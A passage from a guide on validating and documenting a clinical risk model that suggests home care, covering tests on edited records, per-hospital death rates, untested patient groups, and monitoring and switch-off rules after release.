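| Pregnancy lowers risk | Remove pregnancy and related entries from 60 records with a home suggestion | No home suggestion disappears (upper bound 4.9%) | Exclude pregnant patients, because the bound is too weak |
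| A missing kidney test lowers risk | Delete the result from 600 records with estimates of 1% to 3% | 48 suggestions change to home care | Give no score until the result arrives |

The team uses records with estimates just above 1% because a small fall in the estimate can change these patients' care. An estimate of 20% could fall by several percentage points without changing the suggestion, so including many such patients would make the test look more reassuring than it is.

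The difference between a poor entry and an adequate one is clearest for asthma:

| Quality | Entry |
|---|---|
| Poor | "SHAP shows sensible features." |
| Adequate | "In version 1.2, we added asthma, an inhaler and a lung-clinic visit together to 600 randomly chosen records of patients without asthma whose estimated risk was 1% to 3%. No suggestion changed to home care (95% upper bound 0.5%). We did not test patients with both asthma and heart failure. Only 40 low-risk asthmatics in our data went home, too few to show that home care is safe, so the software makes no home suggestion for asthmatics." |

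The poor entry does not name a pattern, a group of patients or a result that would have counted as failure. Another team could repeat the test in the adequate entry and find that the entry is wrong. The adequate entry also separates what the model does with asthma from what would happen to asthmatics at home. No test on edited records can show the latter.

If the team used an explanation method to look for further patterns, they should record whether it revealed a flaw that had been deliberately planted in a model. For example: "We trained a copy of the model to treat patients born in March as low risk. Two colleagues who did not know about this flaw missed it in the SHAP ranking, but one of them found it in the individual risk curves. We therefore do not count an unsurprising SHAP ranking as evidence of safety."

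### Results by site and what nobody tested

The hospitals want no more than 1% of the patients they send home on the model's suggestion to die. To check this against old records, the team counts only patients whom the model rates as low risk *and* whom doctors actually sent home, because survival in hospital says little about survival at home:

| Group | Patients sent home | Deaths within 30 days | Death rate | 95% upper bound |
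|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1,200 | 4 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Hospital B | 900 | 5 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Hospital C | 150 | 1 | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| All three | 2,250 | 10 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Asthmatics, all three | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 11% |

The combined result meets the 1% limit, but only hospital A meets it on its own. Hospital C might be equally safe, but 150 patients are too few to show it. Hospital C could run the model without showing doctors the output until it has more data. Even hospital A's figure may be optimistic, since its doctors chose whom to send home.

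The record should also list what nobody has tested. For this model, the list might include children, patients transferred from other hospitals, combinations of three or more conditions, and patients whose details a clerk enters before a doctor has seen them. Nobody has tested whether doctors would overrule a wrong suggestion, either. Clinicians in the Michigan trial became less accurate when a biased model advised them, even with heat maps, so the team should test a doctor's review before counting it as a safeguard.

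### Monitoring and conditions for withdrawal

After release, staff record every death and intensive-care admission among patients sent home on the model's suggestion. They also record each time a doctor overrules the model and why, and they repeat the tests on edited records after each software update. The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan, and the Commission has until September 2027 to publish a template.

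Before release, when nobody yet depends on the model, the hospitals should agree on the conditions for withdrawing it. Suppose they send 600 patients home on its suggestion every three months and agree to switch it off if eight or more of them die. If the true death rate is 0.5%, they should expect three deaths, and the chance of a false alarm is about 1%. If the rate rises to 2%, they have about a 91% chance of switching the model off after the first three months. At a rate of 1%, exactly their limit, the chance is only about 26%.

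This rule is much less likely to catch a fault that affects only a small group. Suppose a fault in the model kills 10% of patients in a group that makes up one in 50 of those sent home. The hospitals would expect about one extra death in three months, and the chance of reaching eight deaths would be only about 6%. They therefore also need rules that a single case can trigger, such as switching the model off if a patient dies at home and a retest shows that a treatment-related pattern had lowered the estimate. The record should name the person who can switch the model off and say how staff will triage patients without it.
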